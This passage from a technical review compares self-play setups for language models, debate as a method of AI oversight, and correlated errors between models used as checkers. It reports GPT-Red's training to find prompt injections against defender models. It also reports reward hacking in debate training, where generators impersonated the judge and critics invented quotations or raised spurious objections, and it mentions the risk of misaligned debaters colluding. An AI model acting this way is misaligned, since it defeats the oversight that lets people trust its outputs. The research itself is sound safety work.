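
| System and model | Before training | One network | Two networks, proposer frozen | Two networks, both trained |
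|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.57 | 45.01 | 49.12 |
| PasoDoble, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26.84 | 35.10 | 36.05 | 38.27 |
| Tool-R0, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.85 | 30.42 | 41.65 | 47.84 |

Training two networks gave the best results in all three systems, but training a single network still improved on the original model. In Tool-R0, sharing weights reduced the solver's performance far more than freezing the proposer did. Sharing weights was also worse than freezing the proposer in PasoDoble, but by less than a point.

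PasoDoble's comparison isn't perfectly matched, because each network first learned the required format from examples, and the shared network saw examples for both roles. This gave the shared network a head start. It averaged 26.7 before self-play, compared with 24.6 for the separate solver, but the separate solver then overtook it.

*Tool-R0* attributes its 17-point gap partly to conflicting gradients and calls separate parameters "essential" for open-ended tasks of this kind. The ablation compares only scores, so it doesn't establish that cause. The rewards also aren't fully opposed, since the proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver gets right between 25% and 75% of the time. If the gradients do conflict, the difference between the two jobs may be enough to cause it. Alternatively, the gap may arise because the roles train in separate phases, and each phase overwrites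 what the network learned in the other role. However, R-Zero also trains in phases and lost only 3.6 points when the roles shared parameters.

R-Zero's results over time suggest that separation delays the decline without preventing it:

| Step | Score, one network | Score, two networks | Correct labels, one network | Correct labels, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 47.31 | 48.06 | 63.4% | 71.0% |
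| 30 | 46.95 | 48.44 | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| 45 | 45.57 | 49.12 | 32.6% | 48.8% |
| 60 | 43.89 | 46.52 | 33.8% | 42.2% |

The labels are the solver's most common answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. But the two versions train on different questions, so the shared network may have written worse ones. Wrong labels also can't fully explain the decline, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 48.8% were.

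Separate weights don't keep the proposer's questions varied either. Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's proposer lost variety even though R-Zero uses two networks.

### When sharing helps

One reason given for sharing a model between roles is that skills pass between them, as *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* argues. If writing problems teaches a model to solve them, a separate proposer should get better at solving too. Dineen and colleagues gave R-Zero's proposers the solver's mathematics tests. The 4-billion-parameter proposer averaged 32.8%, up from 30.1% before training, while its solver reached 38.3%. The 8-billion-parameter proposer scored 38.8%, compared with 38.9% before training. Writing problems for R-Zero therefore taught the models little about solving them.

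Skills seem to transfer better when the jobs are closer. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, use one network, Qwen3.5-2B, to check whether captions match images. Their system, PROVE, starts with an image and a correct caption, such as one that mentions four divers:

1. The mutator changes one detail, for example from four divers to five.
2. The verifier judges whether the new caption matches the image and explains its verdict.
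3. The repairer uses that explanation to rewrite the caption.
4. The verifier judges the rewritten caption.

The mutator earns one reward when the verifier accepts the altered caption and another when the verifier rejects the repair. The repairer earns one reward when the verifier accepts the repair and another when the second verdict differs from the first. The verifier receives no reward, so its improvement depends on what it shares with the other roles.

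| Arrangement of roles in PROVE | Average on four groups of caption tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 83.22 |
| One network with role prompts | 86.85 |
| Adapter for each role | 86.41 |
| Frozen copy as verifier | 85.12 |
| Frozen outside model as verifier | 86.07 |

Full sharing did best here, though only by 0.44 points over adapters. It also risks accommodation, because a verifier that accepted every caption would reward both other roles. The share of self-play attempts that passed the system's own checks rose from 36.0% to 63.3% during training. Between steps 450 and 600, that share rose by ten points while the average on broader image tests fell from 60.41 to 60.16. But the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of captions with outside labels rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, so the improvement was not just agreement between the roles.

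Other evidence is also mixed. The fixer and bug generator in the code-repair experiments did slightly better with shared weights. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) compares shared and separate policies for cooperating language models. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* reports that the better choice in that comparison depends on the task and the model's size. It also cites a 2021 study by Christianos and colleagues, which found that sharing lets cooperative agents learn from less experience but can interfere with learning distinct roles.

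Some of the apparent disadvantage of sharing may come from how much weight training gives each role. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* tests a system in which three voters answer a problem and an aggregator produces the final answer. Every role earns the same reward if that answer is right, so their rewards don't conflict. With a 4-billion-parameter model, separate adapters reached about 68% on mathematics problems and one shared adapter about 59%. With 1.7 billion parameters, the scores were 50.9% and 46.5%, and with 0.6 billion they were almost the same.

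The aggregator's short outputs gave it a disproportionate share of the shared gradient. When the researchers corrected for this by weighting each role's loss by its average output length, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a shared adapter learned almost as fast as the one with separate adapters and reached a similar peak, after which both declined. Without the weighting, the shared adapter had learned more slowly but stayed near its peak. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

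Sharing weights also helps keep opponents evenly matched, because both roles use the latest version of the model. In SPC, the separately tuned generator fell behind the critic. Separate copies can stay matched if the designer adjusts how much each one trains, but a fixed opponent can't improve. Yuan and colleagues found that models trained against fixed opponents did worse on games they hadn't trained on than models trained through self-play.

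### Different models and many defenders

A different model can contribute knowledge that a copy lacks. PROVE compared two frozen verifiers, an outside model and a copy, and the score was 0.95 points higher with the outside model. The comparison is fairly clean because neither verifier could adapt to the other roles. In Cohere's instruction-following experiments, an outside grader had a much larger advantage over a frozen copy.

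An attacker can also benefit from facing many models instead of one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model of the same name to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as web pages or emails. GPT-Red gets a reward when its attack succeeds within set limits, such as changing only one file or search result. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

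In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then added defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack, so no single method worked on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each attack that beat one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. The paper gives no success rates for the single-defender experiments, so it is unclear how much the extra defenders helped.

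GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in a prompt-injection exercise that was not part of GPT-5.6's training. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks from GPT-Red, so a newly trained attacker would be a harder test.

GPT-Red's defenders were separate models, but they were not independent of it. They were earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not produce.

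## Debates between copies of one model, and the errors both sides share

Different defenders exposed GPT-Red to different weaknesses. Debate usually lacks that variety because both debaters are copies of one model and know the same things. They argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Debate therefore shows how much opposed rewards can achieve when neither side knows anything the other doesn't.

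### Why lying should lose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do:

1. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
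4. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to win.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only needs to assess the point on which the argument ends, rather than compare everything about the two places.

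The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. They considered but rejected rewarding both debaters for honesty, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the pair could therefore agree on consistent lies. They recommended using the same weights for both debaters to keep them equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

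"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance.

### What a debater has to know

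In the digit game, both players saw the whole image, and the researchers assigned one of them to tell the truth. The experiment therefore tested whether an honest debater who knows the answer can win the argument, but not whether a debater would know the answer. Irving and colleagues raise this worry when they ask whether one debater could slip in a hidden flaw that the other fails to point out.

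In another of their examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million (2²⁰) and splits this total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits the count for that half in the same way, and Bob chooses again. After 20 choices only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

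If Bob can count primes, he wins whenever Alice's total is wrong. If her error is about a single number and Bob has to guess each time which half contains it, he wins about once in a million games. At that rate, a group of training attempts almost never includes a win to learn from.

Now suppose both debaters believe that 1 is prime. Alice's total is one too high, but it matches Bob's, so he has no reason to dispute it. The judge may know that 1 isn't prime, but neither debater brings it up.

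*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) makes the case for honesty more precise by proving that, for questions with a suitable debate protocol, the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy with the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. A model with a false belief may still fail to find that strategy.

### Training debaters on stories the judge can't read

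In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages of it that they quoted.

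At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one and used the judge's final confidence in that side as the reward. Training with a variant of DPO then made the more convincing speech more likely. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when it read debates between two copies of the trained model than when it read debates between two copies of the starting one. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, called consultancy, brought no such improvement.

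| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side only | 68% |
| Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both sides together, but neither replies to the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven of the nine points between the first and last rows, and it does not require the speakers to oppose each other. Verdicts were also as accurate after single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation, the mechanism the original proposal relies on, did not yet play a noticeable part.

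Opposition seemed to affect what the models learned. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with, an untrained GPT-4o. Across checkpoints, their win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the training judge.

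### One network as generator and critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied debate to problems where the judge sees everything the debaters see. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model solved a problem as the generator and, under a different prompt, criticised the solution as the critic. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The generator received a reward of r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. The team used known answers only to measure the results.

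| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the generator learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the generator's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy, because a developer without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

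The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it quibbled over the wording of problems and objected to correct solutions, although its prompt told it to confirm them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. They report that Wells and colleagues, in concurrent work, also found that critics won with spurious objections while the generator's accuracy rose.

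In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little, because developers will deploy only the generator's first answer. The critic serves to make weak solutions lose. They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

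The results show that a model can find useful faults in its own work when training rewards it for looking, but not how many errors the generator and critic share. Training with a critic still ended 2.6 points below training with known answers, though the judge may explain part of that gap. When the researchers trained the critic directly on known answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The reward therefore didn't reflect some of what the critic could recognise.

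The researchers paired generators and critics from nearby checkpoints to see whether the roles were still improving. The generator's progress became inconsistent after about 40% of training and the critic's after about 25%. All the opponents came from the same run, so the test doesn't measure how either role would do against a newly trained opponent.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debate without any training. One model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The table compares the judge's macro-F1 scores with a critic and with only the proposer's defence of its answer. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers.

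| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In those pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, as in the story debates.

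Debate can also help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Reading a single adviser's case didn't help. The effect on AI judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

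Carro and colleagues, like Arnesen and colleagues, assigned one debater to the true claim and the other to the false one. The judge therefore always heard a case for the truth, even if the model would not have chosen that side. If the debaters chose their own sides, two copies with the same false belief could both defend it. Assigning sides is a fair way to test judges, but it hides the errors that both debaters share.

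### How copies settle on the majority's answer

In a different kind of debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. They work together, with no judge and no opposed rewards. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) analysed what happens when the models share a misconception.

They assume that a model answers by first inferring an underlying idea, θ, behind the question. The probability of its next answer is then proportional to:

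Σ over θ of P(next answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × [product over earlier answers of P(earlier answer | θ)]

The part before the square brackets is what the model would use alone, and the product inside them is the influence of the other answers. Suppose the question alone leads a model to favour the right idea by 2 to 1, and each wrong answer it reads is twice as probable under the wrong idea as under the right one. After reading one wrong answer, the model is undecided. After three, it favours the wrong idea by 4 to 1, and after six, by 32 to 1. The formula counts the six answers as separate pieces of evidence, even if they come from six copies of one model that all made the same mistake.

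Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of copies grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the most likely idea falls to zero. They also prove that a group's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. The second result doesn't imply that a group does worse than one model answering alone.

One experiment tested how strongly models follow a majority by controlling the 11 responses from the previous debate round. Some were prompted to give a randomly chosen answer and the rest to give a different one, and a model was then asked to respond. The more responses gave the chosen answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it, whether or not that answer was correct.

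In ordinary use, however, groups of six copies beat a single copy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, though many of the gains were small:

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 alone | Six GPT-3.5 | Llama-3 alone | Six Llama-3 | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 80 | 84 | 76 | 78 | 82 |
| School subjects (MMLU) | 73 | 74 | 67 | 70 | 73 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 61 | 63 | 53 | 55 | 56 |
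| Arithmetic | 53 | 88 | 25 | 33 | 76 |

Debate between copies of GPT-3.5 raised its score by 35 points on arithmetic but only two on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. A likely reason is that arithmetic slips differ between attempts, so other copies can correct them, while all copies share the same false beliefs. Mixing two models didn't solve the problem. All 12 mixed groups that the researchers tested were less accurate than six copies of the better model.

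Changing the debate procedure corrected some shared errors. Estornell and Liu removed answers that were too similar, kept those most relevant to the question, and asked the models to list and refute misconceptions in the remaining answers. With these changes, the accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5 rose from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA and from 74% to 79% on MMLU.

Later work extends the analysis. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) applies the same formula to one model answering under different prompts and also concludes that similar responses entrench shared errors. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a group shifts abruptly to a collective bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gives each model a memory of past debates and gives less weight to models whose positions did badly in similar cases.

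Judges can follow a majority in the same way. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical AI judges discuss a verdict, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often if they had started out right than if they had started out wrong. In panels of different models, they switched more often if they had started out wrong.

A zero-sum reward should counter this pressure to conform. But a critic that can't tell which solutions are wrong can only object to all of them, so its objections don't help the judge identify the wrong ones.

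### How often different models make the same mistake

If copies share false beliefs, a designer could use a different model as the critic. How much this helps depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. They measured how often both models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

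| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 40% of the time even if they shared neither a developer nor an architecture. That is about three times the rate expected from chance. Sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to the rate, and sharing an architecture added about eight. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A more accurate critic can therefore have remaining errors that are more like the generator's.

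*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a similarity measure called CAPA. It adjusts for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions just by being right. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that model judges favour models like themselves.

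Shared errors can distort a judge's scores. Suppose a generator answers 70% of questions correctly, and a judge that is right on 80% of them approves any answer that matches its own. Both are right on 65% of questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those joint errors, the judge approves 65% + 9% = 74% of the generator's answers. The measured accuracy is therefore four points too high, and a generator trained on these judgments receives full reward for the 9% of answers that are wrong but approved.

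Newer results show how little a vote can help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority didn't always choose the right answer even when one of the models had.

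For some questions, no available model has the right answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro test. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option.

These studies may overstate the problem. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and be marked as sharing an error. Multiple-choice tests also deliberately include tempting wrong options, which draw different models to the same mistake. Choosing an answer is also a different task from checking one, so a model that picks the wrong option may still recognise the flaw when a critic points it out.

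### Errors that a model sees only in other people's work

A model can also miss an error of its own that it would correct if the user had made it. *Self-Correction Bench* measured this "blind spot" at 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of a model correcting itself reduced it by 76.0%. Neither step gives the model new facts about the questions, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. The paper traces the problem to training data, which rarely shows anyone making a mistake and then correcting it.

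Shared blind spots therefore come in two kinds:

- **Attention or loyalty:** the model could recognise the error, but doesn't look for it or stands by what it has already written.
- **Knowledge:** the model believes the false claim, or can't follow the reasoning well enough to see where it fails.

Changing the role or the apparent author can remove the first kind of error. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic read the solution as someone else's work and couldn't see the generator's private reasoning, so it had no earlier position to defend. Opposed rewards also give the critic a reason to look for errors. These effects may explain why one set of weights can produce a useful critic. They don't require separate adapters or copies.

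Neither change removes the second kind of error, which comes from a false belief the model holds. A model that believes 1 is prime will accept the claim from a user, an opponent or itself. *Self-Correction Bench* tested models on errors they had made naturally. When the errors they had missed were attributed to another author, the models caught only some of them. The rest may have come from gaps in knowledge, or may have been harder to find.

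### What a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers misses 20% of errors, and that an error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get through. If they always miss the same ones, 20% get through and the second checker adds nothing. In general, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that gets through is:

0.04 + 0.16ρ

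At ρ = 0.5, for example, it is 12%. The agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured can't be used as ρ, because they show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often one model misses an error that the other has missed.

Adding checkers helps catch errors that one copy misses through a lapse of attention, but not errors that every copy misses because of a shared gap in knowledge. Suppose each checker misses 20% of all errors. Half of these misses, or 10% of all errors, come from shared gaps, and the other half come from lapses that occur independently in each copy.

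| Number of checkers | All misses independent | Half the misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the middle column, the second copy removes most of the lapses and later copies catch almost nothing more. Rewarding the copies for opposing each other could make them more attentive, but the share that gets through would not fall below 10%. A checker with different knowledge could lower it further. If a third checker from another developer recognised half of the errors that neither copy can recognise, about 5% would get through, plus the few lapses that all three missed.
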